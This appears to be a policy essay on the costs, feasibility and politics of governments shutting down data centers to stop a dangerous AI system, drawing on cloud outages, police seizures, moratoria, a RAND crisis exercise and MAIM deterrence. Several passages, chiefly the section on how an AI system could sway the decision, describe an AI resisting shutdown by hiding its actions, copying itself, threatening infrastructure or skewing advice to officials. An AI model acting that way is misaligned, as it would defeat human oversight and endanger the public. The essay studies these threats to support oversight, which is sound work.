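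### Why one building has so many users

Cloud companies keep their prices down by having customers share machines. One physical server can run dozens of virtual servers, each rented by a different customer, and many of those customers have customers of their own. A clinic may buy appointment software from a small company that rents servers from Amazon, so the clinic depends on Amazon's data center without having a contract with Amazon. Customers of an AI model share hardware even more closely, because one set of chips usually processes requests from many of them at once.

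Programs also depend on other programs. A shopping website may need a login service to identify the customer and a database to check what is in stock before it can take an order. It finds both through the internet's directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). If any of these fails, the website stops working even though its own servers are fine. Suppose a program needs ten other services, and each has a 5 percent chance of running only in the building that officials close. If those chances are independent, the program has about a 40 percent chance of failing, even if its own servers are elsewhere.

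### Amazon's Virginia region, October 2025

One missing DNS record disrupted Amazon's northern Virginia region for about 14 and a half hours on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that updates the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Two copies were running at once. The slower one replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and the faster one then deleted the old list because it was out of date. That left DynamoDB with no address in the region, and the software could not repair the mistake by itself.

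Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but problems continued. The system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with the physical machines it managed. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many machines that it overloaded, and Amazon had no established procedure for handling this. A backlog of network updates then caused the equipment that distributes traffic to drop some healthy servers.

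The failure also affected customers outside Virginia. Some could not sign in to Amazon's control website, and users of one data-analysis service had trouble logging in in every region. Amazon's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then locked out legitimate users.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. An AI system on those servers could therefore have kept working while payment apps failed, although it would have had trouble starting new servers in the region. A government that disabled a region's shared services to stop an AI system might mostly harm bystanders and leave the AI system running.

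Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* estimates that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million. The firm monitors more than 7,000 online services and detected disruptions at about 30 percent of them, but it does not publish the formula it used to turn downtime into dollars. It also sells insurance against outages, so its business benefits from large estimates.

CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses at $38 million to $581 million, probably toward the low end. It estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organizations, including more than 2,000 large ones. The two loss estimates are compatible because insurance covers only part of what companies lose. According to Parametrix, most cyber policies start paying only after 8 to 12 hours. Neither estimate is a good guide to a shutdown that lasts for days, because the worst of this outage came overnight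 in the United States and most services were back by the next afternoon.

### The Daejeon fire

A fire in South Korea led officials to deliberately shut down a shared data center and then try to restart it. On September 26, 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for much of the government. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), an account of a state audit, they had not fully cut power to the battery racks, and sparks apparently started the fire.

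The fire destroyed 96 systems, and officials shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). The precautionary shutdown accounted for about 85 percent of the systems lost in that early count.

According to a February 2026 plan by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, the fire began at about 8:15 p.m., and the power to the burning hall went off at 11:02. The whole center shut down between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning. The restart began on the evening of September 28, after workers repaired the cooling on the lower floors.

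Shutting everything down took three and a half hours, but restarting all the systems that had no connection to the burned floor took a week, until October 5. The Asia Business Daily reports that another hall regained power on October 11 but still could not resume work because many of its systems relied on equipment in a damaged hall next door. Full recovery took 95 days.

People had trouble using mobile identity cards, postal services and the website for booking cremations. Civil servants permanently lost the files on their shared online drive, which had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

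The auditors found that the center had no target times for restoring different systems. Staff began with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

Estimates of the damage differ almost sixfold. The center estimated 59.7 billion won ($44 million) based on the market value of what burned and the cost of clearing up, or 107 billion won counting the price of replacements. An academic association hired by the auditors estimated 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The association's estimate seems more accurate, since the government set aside 178 billion won in emergency funds for the recovery alone.

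### Bystanders in police seizures

In the spring of 2009, the FBI raided two hosting firms in Dallas while investigating companies accused of defrauding AT&T and Verizon of millions of minutes of internet phone traffic. The owner of the first firm said it housed equipment for more than 300 customers, Data Center Knowledge reports. At the second, Core IP Networks, agents appear to have taken every server in a facility used by about 50 businesses, according to *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009).

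One of those businesses was Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers. The warrant did not target it, but agents took all its servers and its backup tapes, according to the company's court filing, quoted in CIO's *When the FBI Raids a Data Center*. The company sued the same day. A federal court refused to order the FBI to return the servers, according to *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (Zetter, 2009).

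Two years later, the FBI raided a data center in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss host DigitalOne rented space. DigitalOne said agents were supposed to take three servers but took many more (Schwartz, *Are You Ready For An FBI Server Takedown?*, 2011). The host said at least 120 companies' websites went offline (Los Angeles Times, *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*, 2011). Its chief executive later said agents had removed one enclosure containing 16 servers (Daring Fireball, *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid*, 2011). If the three target servers were in that enclosure, agents may have found it easier to take all of it.

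In the raid, the bookmarking site Pinboard lost its main database server for about a day. It kept its customers' data because a second server had a full copy, according to Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011). Liquid Motors had backups too, but agents took them along with the servers.

Bystanders can also lose data when the police leave the servers behind. In January 2012, American authorities shut down the file-storage site Megaupload over alleged copyright crimes. The US government (2012) told the court that agents spent about a week copying data from Megaupload's rented servers and kept none of the machines. But the authorities had frozen Megaupload's money, so it could not pay to keep the 1,103 servers running.

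Kyle Goodwin, a user who had stored videos on the site, asked the court to help him get them back. The government replied that it did not have his property and that the court should not make anyone pay to return it. In April 2012, the judge told all sides to work out a plan to protect innocent users' files, according to the digital rights group EFF, which supported Goodwin. Five years later, the court still had not set up a way for users to retrieve their files.

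Goodwin then asked an appeals court to make the trial judge act. TorrentFreak's *Appeals Court Won’t Help Megaupload User to Get His Files Back* reports that the court declined because it did not find that the judge had refused to decide the matter. By then some of the servers had been wiped, and a company storing others warned that half might no longer work, according to Complete Music Update.

Bystanders did not get their data back through either court when they needed it, although neither court ruled that they had no right to it. Officials who shut down a data center should therefore decide beforehand who will preserve other customers' files and pay for the storage.

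### From one account to a whole campus

A government can aim at a single customer, a whole campus or something in between.

| Action | What officials must know | Whose help they need | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an account | Which customer is running the system, and any other accounts it uses | The cloud company | People who use that customer's products |
| Stop one model | Which model it is, and every service that offers it | The developer or the cloud companies | Everyone else who uses the model |
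| Isolate a cluster (a connected group of servers) | Which servers it runs on, and all their outside connections | Network staff at the cloud company or building | Other customers on those servers |
| Close a hall | Which hall it is in, and which circuits feed that hall | The building's operator | Everyone in the hall, and services that depend on it |
| Cut off a campus | Where it is, and all its sources of power | The utility, and fuel suppliers or site staff | Everyone on the campus, and services that depend on it |

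Closing an account does the least harm, but it fails if the AI system has other accounts that nobody knows about. Stopping a model is also fairly precise, as when Amazon withdrew Fable but kept its other models running. But every legitimate user of the model loses it too, and a customer who has made a private copy under another name may be unaffected.

Officials who cut off a campus need to know a lot about the building, which can be hard to learn in an emergency. Five months before the Daejeon fire, an official at the center turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, the building's blueprints were hard to obtain, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025).

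An unexpected power cut can also delay recovery. EPRI's *Failure Event* reports that firefighters cut the power to a South Korean data center during a battery fire in October 2022, and that the internet company Kakao said this had prevented it from recovering data. Kakao's messaging, finance and transportation services were all disrupted. Cutting power to a large campus all at once can also disturb the electricity grid.

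If officials know which building the AI system is in but not which servers it runs on, they might do best to disconnect several halls from outside networks and leave the power on. Customers would lose service immediately, but staff could reconnect each hall as soon as they had checked it, without restarting thousands of machines. They would need to reconnect machines gradually, since Amazon's recovery stalled when too many tried to reconnect at once. The AI system would keep running while disconnected, so this would be a poor choice if the system could do serious harm inside the halls.

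### Training campuses and cloud regions

Shutting down a campus used only for training would disrupt service for very few others, since hospitals and banks don't depend on unfinished models. OpenAI is the only known user of its Abilene campus, but closing it could interrupt ChatGPT because the company also runs finished models there.

In a cloud region that hosts both AI and ordinary computing, the AI chips may be in the same building as unrelated companies' databases, or may depend on the same login system. Cloud companies could make a shutdown much less harmful to other customers by putting AI chips in separate halls with their own power switches and network connections. Some of this separation already happens because large AI halls need different cooling from ordinary ones. Separating login systems and databases would take more work.

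It is much less clear how many essential services would fail if only the AI models stopped. The Amazon outage is weak evidence on this, because the main failures were in databases, login and networking. Hospitals commonly use AI models to draft notes from recorded appointments, and doctors can go back to typing them. Card companies use AI to check payments for fraud, but much of this work uses small, specialized models that would not necessarily stop if a chatbot's data center shut down. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT to American federal agencies for a dollar each for a year. An employee who uses it to draft letters can manage without it for a while.

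A shutdown is more dangerous when a model is one step in an automatic process, such as sorting emergency calls or approving benefit payments, and no trained staff remain to do that step by hand. Governments should ask hospitals, banks and agencies what would happen if the model became unavailable. Some organizations could switch to another company's model within minutes if they had tested it beforehand. Others may have a backup model that runs in the same building, so they could lose both at once.

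### Protecting the other users

A list of critical users is the cheapest precaution, but it is hard to compile. South Korean officials first counted 647 stopped systems in Daejeon and did not correct the number to 709 until October 9, almost two weeks after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. They were counting the government's own systems in its own building. A commercial cloud company has a harder task because it often doesn't know who depends on its paying customers.

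Critical users therefore have to trace their suppliers themselves. Banks and insurers in the European Union already have to keep a register of their technology contracts under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. For critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors. Hospitals and public agencies could do the same and note which data centers and AI models each supplier uses. Governments would have to protect the combined list, because attackers could use it to choose which buildings to hit.

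Backups can be expensive. In 2026, South Korea plans to spend 212 billion won on second copies of 13 systems that run all the time, or about $12 million per system. It plans to spend another 94 billion won on 121 systems that will have only a continuously updated copy of their data, or about $600,000 per system. The running copies are for systems that must return within an hour, such as the resident register. Important office systems may take one to five days to return.

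A backup site can't keep services running until it is equipped. South Korea finished building a backup center in Gongju in May 2023 but left it unused for lack of money, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*.

Some backups are simple. After the Daejeon fire disabled the national system for reporting infectious diseases, health officials used a telephone hotline for the most urgent cases. Within a day, they had also set up online forms on a commercial service for many other cases. For the diseases that officials later compared, the forms recorded 3,913 cases and the restored system contained 4,098.

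An emergency plan should let other customers' data, such as hospital databases, move to another region. It should also block the suspected accounts and any transfer of the model's weights, so that the AI system can't escape through other customers' backups.

Officials and companies also need to rehearse the shutdown and the recovery. South Korea now requires public bodies with backup systems to hold a realistic recovery drill at least once a year. Its state nuclear power company already cuts the power to its headquarters without warning to test whether its backup site takes over. Such drills interrupt service, so they need the support of the organization's head. A cloud company could begin by shutting down one hall at night, when demand is low, after warning its critical users, and see which services fail that no one had listed.

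## Would governments shut down facilities their economies depend on?

Several American states and towns refused or paused new data centers in 2026, but no government has publicly closed a working AI campus because of what an AI system there might do. Closing one would hurt people who already rely on it, and officials would rarely be sure the danger was real.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

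A shutdown is worthwhile if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance that the danger is real, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the shutdown would prevent, and C is the cost of shutting down. Suppose an AI system might do $1 trillion of damage, and a shutdown would prevent a fifth of that and cost $5 billion. Preventing a fifth of the damage is worth $200 billion, so the shutdown pays off if p is above 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5 percent.

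That threshold is low, but acting on it would be very hard politically. A government that shut down facilities whenever the chance was exactly 2.5 percent would be wrong 39 times out of 40, and few ministers would keep their jobs after a third false alarm. The 40 shutdowns would cost $200 billion in total, the same amount that the one justified shutdown would save.

A host with little compute usually prevents a smaller share of the loss. The table keeps L at $1 trillion.

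| Host | Share of loss prevented (r) | Cost (C) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large host | 20% | $5 billion | 2.5% |
| Small host, equally costly shutdown | 2% | $5 billion | 25% |
| Small host, shutdown a tenth as costly | 2% | $500 million | 2.5% |
| Small host, most work moves abroad | 0.2% | $500 million | 25% |

A small host often has less to switch off, so its costs are lower too. Its threshold rises when r falls faster than C, which can happen because of failover. In the earlier four-country example, Malaysia could switch off all the developer's chips on its territory without reducing the total work the model did. If r in the last row fell below 0.05 percent, a shutdown would not be worthwhile even if officials were certain of the danger. The British government used similar reasoning when it rejected a kill switch. But r can be much higher when several hosts act together.

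A government may also count only its own country's losses. A country that would suffer 1 percent of the damage has $10 billion at stake. If a shutdown prevented a fifth of that, it would save the country $2 billion but cost it $5 billion, so such a government would leave the system running even if it was sure of the danger. The rest of the world would lose $198 billion that the shutdown could have saved.

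The formula leaves out time. Suppose officials put p at 5 percent on Monday, when a shutdown would prevent a fifth of the loss. The expected benefit is $10 billion, twice the cost. They wait for better evidence, and by Tuesday p is 20 percent, but the system has copied itself so widely that a shutdown would prevent only 2 percent of the loss. The expected benefit is now $4 billion, less than the cost, even though the officials are four times as confident that the danger is real.

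It also treats the choice as all or nothing. Disconnecting a few halls from the internet for an afternoon might cost $20 million. If that prevented the same fifth of the loss, it would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.01 percent. Officials should therefore work out the threshold for the mildest measure that might succeed before they consider closing a campus.

The estimate of the probability, p, is the weakest part of the calculation, because there is no record of past AI emergencies to base it on. The loss, L, is also hard to value in dollars if many people might die. If the possible loss is human extinction, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any shutdown, so the formula is no longer a useful guide.

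### Reasons to keep the machines running

The direct cost of a shutdown depends heavily on who uses the site. OpenAI's Abilene campus cost about $31.2 billion. If that investment has to pay for itself over five years, each idle day wastes about $17 million, and it would take more than nine months to waste $5 billion. These figures exclude lost sales and harm to users. Shutting down a shared cloud region can cost far more. At the rate Parametrix estimated for Amazon's outage in October 2025, a five-day outage would cost American companies $4 billion to $5.4 billion, although losses might not rise evenly from day to day.

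A host government may care less about a campus sitting idle than about the investment it hopes to attract. Abilene cost roughly $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment. At that price, the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would cost about $38 billion, or around 7 percent of the UAE's annual economic output. Much of that money pays for imported chips, so the country's gain is smaller. But the UAE is trying to become a center for AI, and other investors would notice if it closed its best-known site over a suspicion.

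Local governments have a more immediate interest, because data centers pay property taxes and need few public services. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets a large part of its tax revenue from data centers. The benefit varies, since many places give developers tax breaks.

Governments also increasingly treat data centers as assets they must protect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, a written answer to the UK Parliament, junior technology minister Narayan (2026) called them vital to Britain's prosperity and security. Narayan noted that the government had designated them critical national infrastructure, a category that also includes power and water. That status encourages officials to keep sites running, but it could also help them stop one, because it gives them a reason to learn who operates the site and how it works, which they would need to know to do so.

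Military use would make a shutdown harder to approve, especially if the armed forces rented computers at the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that integrating AI into command and control is becoming essential to military strength, and that advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power. A government that shared this view would hesitate to switch off its chips while a rival's kept running.

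AI companies have the same worry about their competitors. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, lists statements by their leaders. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would favor trying to slow down if other countries did. The bill tries to put pressure on other countries by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. That could influence countries that need American chips, but it would give China another reason to make its own.

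Finally, officials would fear a false alarm. If they close a site and nothing bad happens, the disruption is obvious, but they can't prove that they prevented a disaster. If they wait and the system does serious harm, they can at least argue that the evidence was unclear. Two or three mistaken shutdowns would also make the next warning harder to believe. Officials could reduce this fear by agreeing beforehand on what evidence justifies a short disconnection, so that one person doesn't have to invent a standard during an emergency.

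### Audits, moratoria and ballots

Texas has done more than almost any other state to attract data centers, but in August 2026 it decided to hold up new ones. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), from the Office of the Texas Governor, reports that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the highest demand it had ever recorded. About 90 percent of the requests came from data centers. Abbott ordered regulators to audit the projects before any could move forward, and to deny a grid connection to those that failed.

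The order was somewhat less drastic than it sounded. The governor's office called it a pause on all pending data center requests, according to the law firm Seyfarth. But Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that the audit covered 250 to 300 projects in the first batch that ERCOT was studying, with about 200 gigawatts of demand. ERCOT had already planned to check them, but Abbott moved the checks to the front of the process and added some requirements.

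In September, ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

Abbott wanted to know about public subsidies, power, water, effects on neighbors, and ownership. None of this concerns what the computers will do, although the ownership records could help officials in an AI emergency. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) describes a growing group of companies that promised to meet the governor's standards, including the developer Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara.

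New York went further. French's *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the legislature passed a one-year moratorium on large new data centers in June. Governor Kathy Hochul then imposed a pause of up to a year by executive order on July 14, giving the state time to write rules protecting the environment and the grid, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion.

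New York's moratorium applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counts 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium before New York did, but the governor vetoed it.

On November 3, residents in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, and only one result favored the industry (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. By the earlier rough estimate, a site just under that limit could still run about 38,000 copies of an AI system. A Wisconsin community decided to require voter approval for any development that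 costs more than $450 million. The one result that favored the industry was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

These towns were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where many people already object to a project. But an October poll by Bowling Green State University suggests that opposition is widespread in Ohio, where 71 percent of residents favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. Politicians can evidently win while attacking this industry. Sherrod Brown, the state's newly elected senator, had campaigned heavily on the issue and called his opponent "the face of data centers".

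Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters who rejected data centers were mainly angry about utility costs and pollution. Their votes are therefore weak evidence that the public would support an emergency shutdown over a dangerous AI system. Someone who doesn't want a noisy building nearby may still use a chatbot every day and be angry to lose it.

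### Refusing a new site is easier than closing a working one

Nearly all of these measures stop something that does not exist yet.

| Measure | What it stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Texas audit | Grid connections for projects that have not passed | Sites already connected |
| New York order | New projects above 50 megawatts, for up to a year | Existing sites |
| Ohio town bans | New sites, in some towns only those above 25 megawatts | Sites elsewhere in the state, which has more than 200 |
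| Senate bill, if it passes | Construction and upgrades | Existing sites, without upgrades |

Refusing a new data center deprives a developer of expected profits and a town of future taxes, but closing a working one cuts off a service to customers that day, may put employees out of work, and may lead the owner to demand compensation. Loudoun County's board voted in September to pause new data center applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The county can refuse new data centers while still collecting taxes from existing ones.

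Governments have sometimes stopped computing already under way. China banned a profitable cryptocurrency mining industry in 2021, and an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models worldwide in June 2026. But few people outside the industry depended on the mines, and one of the Anthropic models had been on public sale for only days. Neither case shows that a government would switch off a model its hospitals had relied on for years.

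A moratorium could still affect a later shutdown. If a country stops adding data centers while demand keeps growing, its existing ones will have less spare capacity. That would make it harder for an AI system to move its work after one site closed, which raises r. It would also make every working site harder to replace, which raises C. Whether emergency shutdowns become more attractive depends on which effect is larger.

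The Senate bill would help in a more practical way, by giving officials something close to a national list of AI data centers. The Energy Department would have to publish reports every three months on each site's energy use and financing, though not on which models are there, and it could inspect sites and demand documents. The bill defines AI data centers broadly, including sites that develop or run AI models at scale and sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or racks that draw very large amounts of power. Unlike most of the local measures, it also cites the danger of losing control of AI. Sanders introduced the bill without cosponsors, and it went to a committee.

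### The RAND exercise

In the spring of 2025, RAND began running a two-hour exercise in which people with government experience practiced this kind of decision. They played the president's senior national security officials and had to recommend a response to a cyberattack. RAND ran the exercise four times with different groups.

In the RAND exercise, an attack in late 2025 or early 2026 struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

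| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Other current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

About a third of the 50 participants had worked in government, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of them. The officials came from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, among others. Most of the analysts worked for RAND or other research organizations.

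Participants considered isolating data centers that might be compromised a "no-regret" option, one they would choose whoever was behind the attack. They also wanted to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Once they knew AI agents were responsible, they discussed ways to strike back, from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups sought international cooperation, including with China.

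That last choice shows why participants needed to know who had attacked. If China was responsible, they would have considered the attack an act of war and might have sent forces toward Taiwan. If an AI system was responsible, they would have needed China's help to contain it, which they could hardly expect after sending those forces.

Their other doubts closely match the terms of the formula. They did not know how much more damage was coming (L), which made them more willing to take disruptive action. They were unsure whether a wide shutdown of machines was feasible or which machines to shut down first (r). They asked for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society (C). Two groups worried about public panic, and they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

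The exercise is somewhat encouraging, because experienced people who had never faced such a crisis were willing to isolate data centers before they knew who the attacker was. But the simulated attack had already killed 26 people, and nobody's real career or business was at risk. The RAND account does not give votes on particular measures, so it is unclear how many participants would have cut off a data center full of paying customers. A useful next exercise would start with a suspicious but harmless-looking agent and have someone play the company that owns the building.

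### How an owner or an AI system could sway the decision

The company that runs an AI system usually knows more about it than the government does. RAND's participants expected to need help from AI companies to analyze the agents, and from network owners to see what the agents were doing. Officials may therefore get their estimate of p from a company that would lose billions of dollars in a shutdown. In the opening example, officials who put p at 5 percent should act, but not if the company persuades them that it is 1 percent.

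The company might be right, or it might be sincere but wrong, since its engineers would be using monitoring tools that the system could have deceived. A company can also push up the estimate of C by listing every hospital that uses its cloud or threatening to build its next campus elsewhere. An owner close to the government, as at Stargate UAE, may not need to lobby.

Independent evaluators who already know the system could give officials a second opinion. They would need access before an emergency, because a complicated system takes time to learn. Officials could also ask the company to choose among precautions that cause little disruption, instead of asking whether the system is safe. A company that is confident in its system has less reason to resist a two-hour disconnection than a permanent closure.

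An AI system trying to avoid shutdown could try to change every term in the formula. It could lower p by hiding its actions, lower r by copying itself, and raise C by making itself very useful. C might rise even if the system didn't plan it, because a successful commercial product becomes harder to give up. A hostile system could also threaten to damage a power grid if anyone switched it off. Officials would then have to judge whether it could carry out the threat and whether waiting would make it stronger.

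Officials may be using the suspect AI system for their own work. If a ministry's staff rely on it to summarize intelligence and draft advice, it could leave out evidence or make a shutdown sound reckless. A government should at least have people who can assess an emergency without consulting that system. The government should also have a way to communicate that does not depend on ordinary networks, as one of RAND's groups pointed out.

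Deception could also cause needless shutdowns. A rival state or criminal gang could forge evidence that a harmless system was out of control and get a government to shut down its own data centers, which would be much cheaper than attacking them.

### What other countries could do if a host refused

Foreign governments could start by offering to pay for a shutdown. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and a shutdown would cost the host $5 billion and prevent a fifth of the loss. The expected benefit to the world is $20 billion. A host that would suffer 1 percent of the damage gains only $200 million of that, so it has little reason to pay for the shutdown itself. Other countries could pay the full $5 billion and still expect to be $14.8 billion better off. They would need to agree quickly on who paid, and a host might exaggerate its losses. An emergency fund with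 rules written in advance could reduce both problems.

Other governments could also offer to run the host's essential services from their own data centers for a while, or share the intelligence that worried them. If persuasion failed, they could order the operator's headquarters to act, withhold chips or impose sanctions. The more extreme options are sabotage and military force.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run and eventually bomb data centers. Because states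 would expect this response, none would make such a bid.

The proposal mainly concerns states racing for power, but it also applies to a host that won't stop a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival would act because a state that controls a very powerful AI threatens everyone else's survival, and so does a state that loses control of one. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy.

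A rival's threat to destroy a data center can give a reluctant host a financial reason to shut it down. If the host sees a 20 percent chance that the rival will destroy its $31.2 billion campus, its expected loss from refusing is more than $6 billion. The host would do better to accept a shutdown that costs $5 billion, even if it thought the AI system was completely safe. But a rival could use the same threat to close a harmless data center that was outcompeting the rival's own companies.

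Critics have questioned whether rivals would detect a dangerous project in time, and whether sabotage would stop it. Satellite images can show a data center under construction, but not which model is running inside. Sabotage could badly delay a training run that needs one enormous cluster. It would do much less damage to a finished model with copies of its weights in several countries, because the developer could move its work, as most of Amazon's customers did after the Iranian drone strikes.

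The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, based on its own judgment of what a rival's computers were about to do. If it was wrong, it would have attacked another country over an ordinary commercial project, and that country might respond with force. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they list defining the thresholds for escalation, signaling intentions and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no purely technical solution.

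One proposal to make the system more stable is for states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build AI data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. But American developers are building nearly all their large AI data centers fairly close to cities. Fear of attack might lead states to hide their chips or put them underground, which would make them harder for the host's own police to reach.

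Greater openness seems the most useful of the three measures, because it could help even if nobody believed the threats. A host that had shut down a dangerous system could let foreign inspectors confirm that the machines were off. If the host believed the alarm was false, it could show the inspectors why before another government decided to attack.
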